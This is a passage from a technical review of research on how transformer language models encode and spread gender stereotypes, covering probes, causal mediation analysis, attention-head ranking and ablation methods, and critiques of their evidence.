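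Ablating these numbers gave no sign that they mattered. D'Souza set each of the 100 highest-scoring numbers in the embeddings, attention heads and feed-forward outputs to zero, one at a time. The likelihood of the stereotyped completions changed by 0.03% or less on average, and between 41% and 51% of the ablations made those completions more likely.

The second experiment used a probe. D'Souza recorded the outputs of all attention heads for each sentence and kept the highest value of each number across the word positions. For GPT-2, this gives 12 layers × 12 heads × 64 numbers, or 9,216 per sentence. The probe received a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence in random order and predicted which one was stereotyped. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama, compared with 50% by chance.

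D'Souza then estimated Shapley values, first for the heads and then for the individual numbers within the top 10% of heads. Removing about 20% of the heads brought the probe down to chance, but so did removing only about 5% of the individual numbers. If those numbers held the stereotypes that the models act on, setting them to zero while the models ran should have changed the models' preferences. It hardly did:

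| Model | Stereotype score before | after | Language modelling score before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 55.97 | 55.85 | 90.78 | 90.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22 | 57.68 | 91.14 | 90.97 |

With 4,229 items, these changes amount to a net shift of about five items for GPT-2 and 23 for Llama. On the items whose options differ by a single word, GPT-2's stereotype score fell only from 61.78 to 61.68.

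D'Souza attributes this to the many redundant pathways that carry the stereotype to the output. Suppose the stereotype corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) in the residual stream, and the running vector is (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3), so the stereotype's strength is (1.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 1.0. If the ablated numbers had contributed (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), removing them leaves (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) and halves its strength to 0.5. The rest continues to the output, and later heads can add to it by reading what the input embeddings supplied.

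GPT-2's input embeddings alone, before any attention, contain enough information for a separate probe to reach 73.4% accuracy. This probe did best on race, at 78.0%, and reached 66.3% on gender. Probes on the position vectors had accuracy close to chance.

For GPT-2, the outputs of 144 attention heads gave the probe no clear advantage over the input words, which suggests that the probe may have learned only which words tend to appear in StereoSet's stereotyped sentences. The numbers with high Shapley values may simply help to identify those words. The probe was also a large neural network of the kind that Hewitt and Liang found prone to memorising. Its first layer alone had nearly 19 million weights for GPT-2, for only 4,229 sentence pairs, and D'Souza reports no control task.

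The size of the intervention may also matter. D'Souza removed about 400 numbers from GPT-2, about as many as six of its heads produce, whereas Ma and colleagues removed dozens of whole heads from T5-base. Even if a probe's accuracy falls to chance, the information may remain elsewhere in the model, where a newly trained probe could find it, as with concept erasure. Training a new probe on the ablated model would help separate the explanations. If the new probe still succeeded, other components must carry the information, as D'Souza suggests. If it failed while the model's preferences stayed the same, those preferences must depend on something the probe does not detect.

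## How attention carries and amplifies word associations

A probe can detect a stereotype in the vector at "nurse", but *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) points out that only attention heads can move gender information from there to the last word of "The nurse said that". These heads can spread a stereotype, but they can also correct one when the sentence contains better evidence of the nurse's gender.

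### One head in two sentences

If we ignore the final rescaling, one head's direct contribution at "that" to the log-odds of "she" over "he" is

contribution = Σⱼ αⱼ sⱼ, with sⱼ = (W vⱼ) · (u(she) − u(he))

Here αⱼ is the head's weight on word j, vⱼ is that word's value vector, and W is the head's output matrix. The number sⱼ measures how strongly the vector copied from word j favours "she".

Suppose the head gives "nurse" a weight of 0.6, the vector copied from "nurse" has s = 1.5, and the other words have s = 0. The head adds 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of "she" by e^0.9, or about 2.5. If the two pronouns were equally likely before, "she" now has 71% of their combined probability.

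In "The man who works as a nurse said that", the same head might give "man" a weight of 0.5 and "nurse" 0.3. If the vector copied from "man" has s = −2.0, the sum is 0.5 × (−2.0) + 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.55. The head now pushes the prediction towards "he", although none of its matrices have changed. "Man" contributes in the opposite direction to "nurse" and, because the weights must add up to 1, also reduces the weight on "nurse".

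The head can add at most 1.5 in the first sentence, even if it gives "nurse" all its weight. The total can be larger only if earlier layers have strengthened the association at "nurse" or other heads also copy it. Three heads that each add 0.9 together multiply the odds by about 15, so a modest association at one word can become a strong preference at another.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

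To find the components that do this in a real model, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, the method behind their aspirin analogy. They start from their bias ratio y, which for a nurse is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". The three effects are then

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with the component as for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component as for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

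In "The nurse said that", the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Suppose setting one component to its "man" value raises y from 0.14 to 0.21. The indirect effect through that component is then 0.5. If y reaches 12.9 when "nurse" changes to "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value, the direct effect is 91.1.

Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 sentences, made by combining 169 occupations with 17 templates such as "The nurse cried because". They replaced stereotypically female occupations with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". The average total effect was 112.3 for the smallest standard GPT-2 and 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so nearly all of the effect comes from training.

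The total effect measures more than stereotypes, because the replacement words are gendered by definition. If GPT-2 gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", y would be 1, but replacing "nurse" with "man" would still have an effect of 13.1 − 1 = 12.1. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the meaning of "man" and have little to do with the stereotype about nurses.

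The paper used these sentences to test what it calls neurons. These are the individual numbers in the running vector at the occupation word, 768 per layer, rather than feed-forward neurons.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from WinoBias and a similar collection, Winogender. One WinoBias example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer, so their relative probability indicates which person the model links to "she". The researchers then made a second version of the sentence with "he" in place of "she". To measure a head's indirect effect, they ran the "she" version but gave the head its attention weights from the "he" version. In the one-head example, this changes the weights α but not the copied content s.

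### A few heads and a few neurons

In the smallest GPT-2, changing the weights of only 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect on WinoBias as changing all of them. The first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. The three heads with the largest effects attended from the pronoun to different parts of the sentence: one in layer 5 to the person who fitted the stereotype, another in layer 5 to the words after that person, and one in layer 4 to the other person.

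The heads worked largely independently. The sum of their separate effects differed from the effect of changing all heads at once by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the version of GPT-2. More of the total effect passed through the attention weights than around them in every version tested except the smallest, a compressed model called DistilGPT-2.

The remaining 134 heads may still matter. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten strong heads can match the total while the others partly cancel out. The WinoBias result also comes from a favourable sample, because Vig and colleagues excluded sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160.

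Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Of these, 57% were in the embeddings (layer 0) or the output of the first block (layer 1). This concentration is partly due to the experiment's design. Replacing all 768 numbers in the embedding of "nurse" with those of "man" is the same as replacing the word, so the embedding layer can always produce the entire effect. A change at layer 6 can't affect what earlier heads have already copied from "nurse".

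The separate effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all changed together. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. But measuring effects as ratios would create a large gap even without reinforcement. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4%, whatever the others do, their separate effects add up to 4.0. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50.5, for a joint effect of 49.5. For a single sentence, multiplication alone can turn a sum of 4.0 into at most about 54. The remaining difference could come from real interaction or from averaging over sentences with very different effects.

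Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right, also had a few dominant heads. For BERT and its relatives, the result depended on how the researchers scored continuations of several words, because these models do not directly give probabilities for them. None of these five models shared GPT-2's pattern across neurons. In most of them the effect declined gradually across layers, while in Transformer-XL it rose through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for this.

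The concentration in early layers also depends on which gender is tested. When the researchers replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in a medium-sized GPT-2 were spread much more evenly across the layers. This result is hard to interpret because "they" could also refer to several people.

### Where later tracing studies found the association

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the same analysis to GPT-2 and BERT before and after two debiasing methods: training on text with swapped gender words and training with stronger dropout. The largest changes were in the first two layers, including the embeddings. The weights that attention heads gave to gendered words also changed. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the associations may originate in the early layers.

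The debiasing had mixed results, so the changes in these layers do not show that it removed a stereotype from them. Training on gender-swapped text lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 55.0, where 50 is ideal. But it raised the effect size on a SEAT test of mathematics, arts and gender from −0.02 to 0.86.

Other researchers found that feed-forward layers matter more than attention. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced gender bias in a medium-sized GPT-2 on StereoSet sentences and found that feed-forward layers played a much larger role than attention in the lower layers, peaking at layer 5. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the feed-forward outputs at the occupation word with those for a different occupation. Doing this in layers 1 to 5 was enough to reverse the model's gender preference in 75% of samples for Llama 3 8B and 73% for Mistral 7B, but in fewer for Llama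 2 7B.

These findings fit those of Vig and colleagues if early layers build up the association at the occupation word and heads in the middle layers then copy it to the end of the sentence. But the studies used different sentences and measured effects at different word positions, so none of them tested the whole sequence. D'Souza also found peaks at layers 0 and 5 of GPT-2, which had 30 and 23 of the 200 highest-scoring attention numbers. An even spread would put about 17 in each layer. These peaks are weak support because the ranking used the same unstable activation ratios as before, and ablating the numbers that scored highest on those ratios had almost no effect.

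### Amplification relative to the training text

Amplification means that an association is stronger in a model than in a stated baseline. It already occurs in static word vectors. To look for it in transformers, researchers have compared models with their training text, employment statistics and their own embeddings.

Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with Dolma, its training text. For each of 220 occupations, they calculated the share of women in the text and in what the model wrote, then averaged the differences:

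change = average over occupations of (women's share in the output − women's share in the training text)

The change was −8.5 percentage points for the base model, so women were even scarcer in its output than in the text. It was +10.5 points after the model was trained on example answers, and +27.1 points after further training on preferred and rejected answers.

Women's share can rise on average without stereotypes weakening. Suppose a model raises the share of women among nurses from 70% to 80% and lowers it among engineers from 20% to 10%. The average change is zero, but the gap between the two occupations grows from 50 to 70 points. In Thaler and colleagues' sector figures for the final model, women's share rose by 29.3 points in cleaning jobs but by only 10.0 in construction, so the gap between these sectors was 19 points wider than in the training text. The gap was also 10 points wider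 in the base model and 6 points wider after the first stage of further training.

The final model amplified the contrast between some traditionally male and female jobs and reduced it for others. For example, the gap between architecture and engineering jobs and cleaning jobs shrank because the share of women rose by 50.9 points in architecture and engineering, far more than in cleaning.

The comparison is also imprecise because Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in training sentences that mention an occupation, but classified the models' responses as a whole and discarded those that mentioned both genders. The base model also completed unfinished sentences, while the later versions answered questions.

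### Larger models and stronger effects

Model size can change an association even when the text stays the same. Vig and colleagues measured total effects in four standard versions of GPT-2, which learned from the same collection of web pages:

| Version | Parameters | WinoBias | Winogender | Occupation sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
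| Large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

On WinoBias, changing the pronoun raised the ratio y by an average of 25% in the smallest version and 105% in the largest. Without the exclusions that made the sample favourable, the averages still rose from 12% to 66%, so the exclusions don't explain the increase. On the occupation sentences, the effect did not grow steadily with model size, although it was again strongest in the largest version.

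Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately, including its biases. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better at working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model that barely connects "she" with either the nurse or the farmer will change its prediction little when "she" becomes "he", whatever it has learned about nurses. Neither explanation requires larger models to exaggerate the biases in their training text. Vig and colleagues did not measure the associations in that text, so their results show that measured bias grows with model size, but not that models amplify the bias in the text.

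### Amplification relative to employment

Kotek, Dockum and Sun tested four unnamed models released in 2023 for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave the models ambiguous sentences, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked, for example, who was late. They used 15 sentence patterns, swapped the occupations and the pronouns, and asked each question three times.

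With "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation than with "he". With "he", they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one than with "she". They mentioned the ambiguity in only 5% of answers. But like the head in the earlier example, the models followed the evidence in the sentence when there was some. When names made the answer clear, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", they chose the person whose name matched the pronoun in 97% to 99% of cases.

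The models' choices correlated more strongly with people's ratings of how male or female an occupation seems than with US employment statistics. For "he", the rank correlation was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with employment. For "she", the two correlations were closer, at 0.49 and 0.46. Compared with both the ratings and the employment statistics, the models chose stereotypically female occupations too often for "she" and stereotypically male ones too rarely. Kotek and colleagues found no corresponding exaggeration for "he".

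Some of this exaggeration may come from asking for a single answer. Suppose 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and nothing else in the sentence favours either person. The probability that "she" is the nurse is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A model that calculates this correctly but always names the more likely person will choose the nurse every time. The four models gave the same answer to all three repetitions in about 90% of cases, so they may have been choosing in roughly this way.

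A weaker version of the same effect occurs when a model writes freely. Users can set a temperature, which divides all the scores before the final softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a 60% preference (1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1). The output is then more stereotyped than the model's probabilities at temperature 1.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) later found a different pattern in free writing. Ten prominent models, asked to write stories about people in various occupations, consistently overrepresented women, yet the distribution across occupations was closer to human stereotypes than to employment data. The paper attributes the surplus of women to training after the initial stage, but comparing finished models cannot establish this.

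Gadhia and colleagues could test that explanation because versions of OLMo 3 from each training stage are public. In the 7-billion-parameter model's stories about people in 15 occupations, the odds of a female character rose to 2.31 times the base model's odds after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. In nearly all of the 84 occupations first considered, the base model already wrote about more women than employment figures would suggest, so later training increased an existing surplus.

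Multiplying the odds by 3.14 adds about 1.14 to the log-odds. This would raise the share of women from 50% to 76% in an evenly mixed occupation, but from 10% to 26% in a mostly male one. Ranking the occupations by their share of women would give the same order as before. In the fitted model, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The calculation assumes the same shift for every occupation, so it cannot by itself show that training moved them all equally.

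Female words were 7.7% more common than male words in the example answers, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, so the answers do not explain the shift. Gadhia and colleagues found the stages at which the surplus grew, but not what in the training caused it.

### Amplification inside BERT

*Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT's layers with its own embeddings. The study measured attention on 60,548 Wikipedia sentences that contained an occupation and pronouns of both genders. In one sentence, a woman ("she") performed with a man ("him") and later became a nurse.

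They added up the attention from the occupation to the male pronouns, M, and to the female pronouns, F, and calculated

b = (M − F) / √(M² + F²)

They then swapped the genders of the pronouns, calculated b again and multiplied the two values to separate the effect of gender from that of word order. If "nurse" gives "she" a weight of 0.3 and "him" 0.1, b is −0.63. If "nurse" attends more to whichever pronoun comes first, the swap reverses the sign of b and the product is −0.40. If it still attends more to the female pronoun after the swap, for example with weights of 0.20 and 0.15, the second b is −0.20 and the product is +0.13. Li and colleagues count positive products as bias.

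The score was higher after BERT's query and key matrices than in the embeddings. It became negative after the attention heads averaged the value vectors, then rose again in the rest of the layer. Li and colleagues conclude that attention layers alternately strengthen and weaken gender bias.

This is weak evidence of stereotypes, because the score detects only a consistent preference for one gender. If "engineer" always attended more to "she", the product would also be positive. The score also leaves out what the heads copy from each word. Li and colleagues did not test whether the layers with higher scores had a larger effect on BERT's predictions.

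### Stereotypes against pronouns in the text

In most of these tests, the sentence gives no information about the person's gender. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied cases where it does in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Pronoun fidelity means continuing to use the pronoun that a text has already given for a person. One example refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model must then fill in the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair".

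A model could correctly link the technician to "they", repeat the most recent pronoun ("she"), or follow the stereotype and choose "he". Earlier work on the same dataset found that a single sentence about another person reduced models' accuracy by 34%, in a task where people make almost no mistakes.

Trinley and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. In six of them, they looked for parts of the running vector that correspond to each influence. Their method, boundless distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the vector and selects some of the rotated numbers. It then copies these numbers from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If the copied numbers encode the stereotype, for example, the model should predict the pronoun stereotypically associated with the occupation in the first text.

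An initial search found such a set for each influence in all six models. For the stereotype, copying produced the predicted result in 60% to 90% of cases at the best layer. In further tests, the rotation for recency was distinct, but the rotations for the correct link and the stereotype performed similarly on the same sentences. The model may therefore store "this technician is they" and "technicians are he" in overlapping parts of the vector.

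To combine the influences, Trinley and colleagues fitted a simple formula. For each possible pronoun a, it adds a weight for every influence that favours a:

score(a) = w(link) if the link gives a + w(recency) if a is the latest pronoun + w(stereotype) if a fits the stereotype

The last two weights can differ between pronouns. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, whose similarity to the ten models' probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but the similarity can be high even when the predictions are poor. If a model gives three pronouns probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, a formula that always predicts one third for each has a similarity of 0.83.

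When the formula included only the stereotype, similarity was between 0.870 and 0.991. Leaving out only the stereotype lowered similarity in every model, though usually by less than 0.03. Leaving out the correct link often made no difference, and in one model it raised similarity by 0.022. So the stereotype still affects predictions when the text gives the right pronoun, but recency can account for much of the same behaviour.

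Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved. They changed the order of the sentences to separate heads that retrieve the technician's pronoun from heads that repeat the most recent pronoun. In OLMo 2 1B, switching off 11 heads of the first kind reduced accuracy on 50 test texts from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the selected heads had no more effect than switching off random ones.

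Heads that repeat the latest pronoun were more widely distributed in most models, and switching them off could raise accuracy. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing a single one raised it from 46% to 90%. This fits the idea that the two kinds of head compete with each other, as "man" and "nurse" do within a single head in the earlier example.

Trinley and colleagues believe that stereotypes affect the answer through the same heads that retrieve the correct pronoun. They infer this from the overlap between the two rotations, since the head experiment tested only pronouns given in the text. If they are right, switching off these heads to reduce stereotyping would also make a model worse at retrieving "they" for a particular technician who uses that pronoun.

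## Finding and switching off the attention heads involved

Since 2020, researchers have tried several ways to rank attention heads by how much they contribute to a stereotype, and several ways to switch them off. The results depend on both the ranking method and the method of switching heads off.

### Ranking heads with an association test

Vig and colleagues measured each head's indirect effect by changing it and running the model again. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, first released in 2023, score all heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a mask m, which is normally 1, and calculate how the size of the SEAT effect responds to a small change in m:

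bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

A positive score means that turning the head down should weaken the association. Switching off a head with a score of 0.05 should lower the effect size by about 0.05, provided the effect size changes linearly as m goes from 1 to 0.

Most of the 144 heads in BERT scored close to zero for gender. Forty-five heads, spread across all layers, had positive scores, and a few of these scored much higher than the rest. Heads with negative scores counteract the gender association.

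Yang and colleagues checked the ranking with a counter-stereotype test. They collected sentences from a Reddit forum that contained a gender word and a matching stereotype, such as "women" and "emotional". They then swapped the gender word and compared the attention weight from the stereotype word to the gender word. In one BERT head with a positive score, the weight from "emotional" to "women" was 0.0167, but the weight to "men" was only 0.0073. On average, heads with positive scores had significantly higher weights in the original sentences (t = 3.18 for BERT and 2.90 for GPT-2). Heads with negative scores showed no significant difference. The test supports the ranking, but it measures only attention weights, not what a head passes on.

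Yang and colleagues then switched off groups of heads in BERT. They tracked damage to its language ability with perplexity, which is exp(−average log-probability of the correct word). A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Because BERT fills gaps, its perplexity is calculated by hiding each word in turn.

| Heads switched off | SEAT effect size | Perplexity |
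|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 3 with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Switching off three of the 45 heads chosen by the ranking reduced the association measured by SEAT by a tenth. Switching off the other 42 as well brought no further reduction, so most of the association remained. Removing all 45 damaged the model about as much as removing 45 random heads.

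Yang and colleagues had used SEAT both to select the heads and to measure the effect of switching them off, so they repeated the experiment with a measure based on BERT's probabilities for "she" and "he". Switching off the top 15 heads lowered the score for mathematics and arts from 1.23 to 0.71, but the score for career and family fell only from 1.39 to 1.28, and the score for science and arts rose slightly. With all 45 heads off, the score for career and family rose to 1.57. They reported no results on this measure for the three heads that did best on SEAT.

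### Three searches in GPT-2

Different ranking methods might also find different heads. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues tested this on the smallest standard GPT-2 in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, using 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that". They compared three methods:

- Mediation is the method of Vig and colleagues, applied here to each head's output. The researchers kept the ten heads with the largest indirect effects.
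- Automated circuit discovery tests the connections between components one at a time and deletes those it can replace without changing the prediction. What remains is a circuit.
- A learned mask gives every head a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the values together to change the pronoun as much as possible while using few heads and leaving other predictions alone.

Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods, and most of the heads the methods found were in the last four layers. Vig and colleagues found their strongest heads in layers 4 and 5, but they changed attention weights in WinoBias sentences, where the model links a pronoun to one of two people. Chintam and colleagues changed head outputs at the last word, just before the model predicts a pronoun. The two studies may therefore have found different steps of the process.

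Chintam and colleagues trained the heads further instead of switching them off. They used natural sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns and kept the rest of the model fixed. The table shows percentage improvements over the original GPT-2, so negative numbers mean the model got worse. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes in the bias scores.

| Parts trained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | WinoBias | Occupation sentences |
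|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −1.4 | 4.6* | 2.3 |
| 10 random heads | −17.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Attention in the last 4 layers | −12.6 | −0.2 | 4.2* | 3.2* |
| Heads found by mediation | −16.6 | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* |
| Heads found by the learned mask | −17.5 | 4.8* | 0.9 | 2.9* |

The heads found by circuit discovery gave the same figures as those found by mediation. Knowing which heads to train clearly helped on CrowS-Pairs, where training random heads brought no improvement. It did not help on WinoBias, where training all attention in the last four layers worked better and raised perplexity less. Training the chosen heads harmed language ability about as much as training ten random heads.

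### Zero, average or swap

To switch off a head, a researcher has to choose a replacement for its output. Suppose a head adds 5.2 to one number in the running vector after "nurse" and 4.8 after "engineer". Setting the output to zero removes the difference of 0.4, but also the constant of about 5 that later layers have adapted to during training, so any change in behaviour could come from either removal. Setting the output to its average, 5.0, removes only the difference.

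Zero ablation is still the most common choice. It needs no reference sentences, and developers can delete the head permanently. Average ablation is gentler, but its result depends on which texts are averaged, and it preserves anything the head does in every sentence, such as a constant push towards "he". Swapping in the output from a matched sentence, as Vig and Chintam did, keeps the head's output realistic. But the swap tests only the difference between those two sentences, and it cannot be used to repair the model because every new input would need its own matched sentence.

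*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) applied average ablation to search models, transformers that turn a query and a document into one vector each and rank documents by the dot product. The researchers paired 118 gender-neutral queries with documents in male, female and neutral versions, and traced why the versions scored differently. The gender signal was already present in the input embeddings. In a six-layer model, five heads in the last two layers then gathered it into the document's final vector, with the strongest effects in the last layer. In four of the five models tested, the effects were concentrated in a similarly small set of late heads, while in the fifth they were spread more widely.

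Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages reduced the score differences, especially those between male and female versions. It did not work on the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases, the query also contained the neutral word, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", which gave the neutral document an advantage unrelated to gender.

Chen and colleagues found that the heads attend more to words from the query when the document is relevant, and conclude that the heads carry information about both gender and relevance. However, this type of model encodes the document without seeing the query, so the heads cannot be comparing the two texts. They more likely pick out the words that best summarise the document, including gendered ones. In either case, switching them off risks making the search results worse.

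The researchers also tried adding a gender direction. At the late heads, this shifted scores towards female or male documents as intended. At the embeddings, it shrank the differences whichever way they pushed, which could just be the effect of added noise.

### Whole heads or subspaces

If a head has several functions, it may be better to remove only part of its output. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, does this with a method called ROBIN. It starts from pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronouns. For each sentence, it measures how strongly the model's error on the pronoun responds to changes in a head's attention weights, a quantity g. The ranking score combines the average of g with the average of its square, after putting both on a common scale:

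F = z(average of g) + z(average of g²)

The squared term gives higher scores to heads that respond sharply to a few sentences. But the score averages the two versions of each sentence instead of comparing them, so a head that helps predict pronouns of any gender would also rank highly.

For each selected head, ROBIN subtracts the "he" output from the "she" output in up to 400 pairs and finds the four main directions of these differences. It then removes those four directions from the head's output x:

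x′ = x − VᵀV x

The rows of V are the four directions. Each head in these models produces 64 numbers, so removing the four directions leaves 60 dimensions. Jahan compared this with setting whole heads to zero, using the top 20 heads in both cases. The pronoun gap is the average difference between the model's probabilities for the two pronouns, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap: original | heads zeroed | subspace removed | Perplexity: original | heads zeroed | subspace removed |
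|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

Removing the subspace preserved language ability much better. The two methods' rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the choice of heads probably explains little of this difference.

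The evidence that ROBIN reduces stereotypes is weaker. Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that this may exaggerate the benefit. On StereoSet, the overall stereotype score moved slightly further from 50 in all four models. The gap between a model's probabilities for "she" and "he" can also shrink while their ratio stays the same. If they fall from 60% and 20% to 3% and 1%, the gap drops from 40 points to 2, but "she" is still three times as likely.

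### One head or a group

*Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) scores attention heads one at a time, removing each and recording the change in bias and in perplexity. It can then delete heads that add to bias but matter little for language modeling. The method is easy to interpret, but the paper notes that the effect of removing several heads is not simply the sum of their individual effects.

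Suppose two heads each push a prediction 1 unit towards "she" and the rest of the model pushes it 1 unit towards "he", for a total of 1 unit towards "she". Removing either head makes the prediction neutral, but removing both leaves it 1 unit towards "he", which is as biased as before. *Attention Pruning* (2025) therefore searches for whole groups of heads with simulated annealing, which tries many random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. The Shapley values that Ma and colleagues used address the same problem by averaging each head's effect over many groups. Group methods can find combinations that tests of single heads miss, but they need far more evaluations and make it harder to say what any one head does.

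*BiasGym* (2025) makes the heads easier to find by first building into the model a chosen bias that a special token triggers. It then ranks heads by how much they favour the biased answer over the unbiased one and zeroes the highest-ranked ones. The heads that respond to an added bias may not be the ones that carry a bias learned from ordinary text.

### When broken text counts as fair

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, reported some of the largest improvements from switching off heads. They asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Models chose a group much more often when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step. Their method, DiffHeads, scores each head by how closely its output aligns with a reference vector v built from the answer:

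score = average over the answer's tokens of max(0, output · v)²

Han and colleagues' method scores attention heads on unfair and fair answers, then zeroes those that score highly only on the unfair ones. When the models answered directly, the share of unfair responses fell from 57.9% to 28.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. They describe the loss of ability as minimal, but Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% on a mathematics test and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a knowledge test.

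Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the procedure on the same two models and found no set of heads whose removal made the answers fairer. The original description leaves some details open, so Alam tried two versions on each model. The share of unfair answers rose by 1 to 11 percentage points in three of the four cases. In the fourth it appeared to fall by 13 points, but 31% of the model's output could no longer be classified as either fair or unfair. Counting such output as "not unfair" would make a broken model look fairer. Alam points out a similar case in *Attention Pruning*, where pruning heads at random gave the best bias score in a comparison, but perplexity was about a million times higher than normal.

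Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Among the sets that didn't break the model, Qwen's share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% when all heads were on. Han and colleagues had compared their heads with a random baseline, but a single random set could have produced any result in this range.

To check that the experiment could detect an effect, Alam reversed the selection and removed heads that scored highly only on fair answers. This turned refusals into choices on 8 questions for Qwen and 13 for Llama, with no changes in the opposite direction. The procedure can therefore find heads that matter for refusing to answer, which is mostly what Han and colleagues counted as fair. The replication used compressed versions of the models and only 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, so it cannot fully rule out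 the original result.

A ranking of heads can mislead, as Alam found when trying to explain the scores. The ranking of Qwen's heads was almost the exact reverse of a ranking by response to long answers (a correlation of −0.95), which suggested that the method was detecting length. Alam then used different prompts to vary the length. Among very short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, while the choice of prompt explained 64% across all answers. The short answers labelled unfair were also almost exactly the ones that named a social group, so the scores cannot show whether the heads respond to a stereotype or just to words such as "women".

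### Does a head's role transfer?

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks what evidence would justify giving a head a role at all. The study distinguishes four properties:

- Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a probe can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- Reversibility: putting the original output back into the same prompt repairs the damage.
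- Transfer: inserting the output into a different prompt carries the supposed function with it.

Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In problems about clock times, one head in Qwen evidently carried something general about the prompt instead of the operation. It had looked like a good candidate for storing the operation because it belonged to a group of five whose removal damaged answers to these problems far more than other answers, and because restoring its output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied its output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, as expected if the head stored "add", but copying from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34.

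None of the heads that Quirke put through the full test transferred its supposed function cleanly. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and none of the tasks involved stereotypes, so the results apply to "bias heads" only by analogy.

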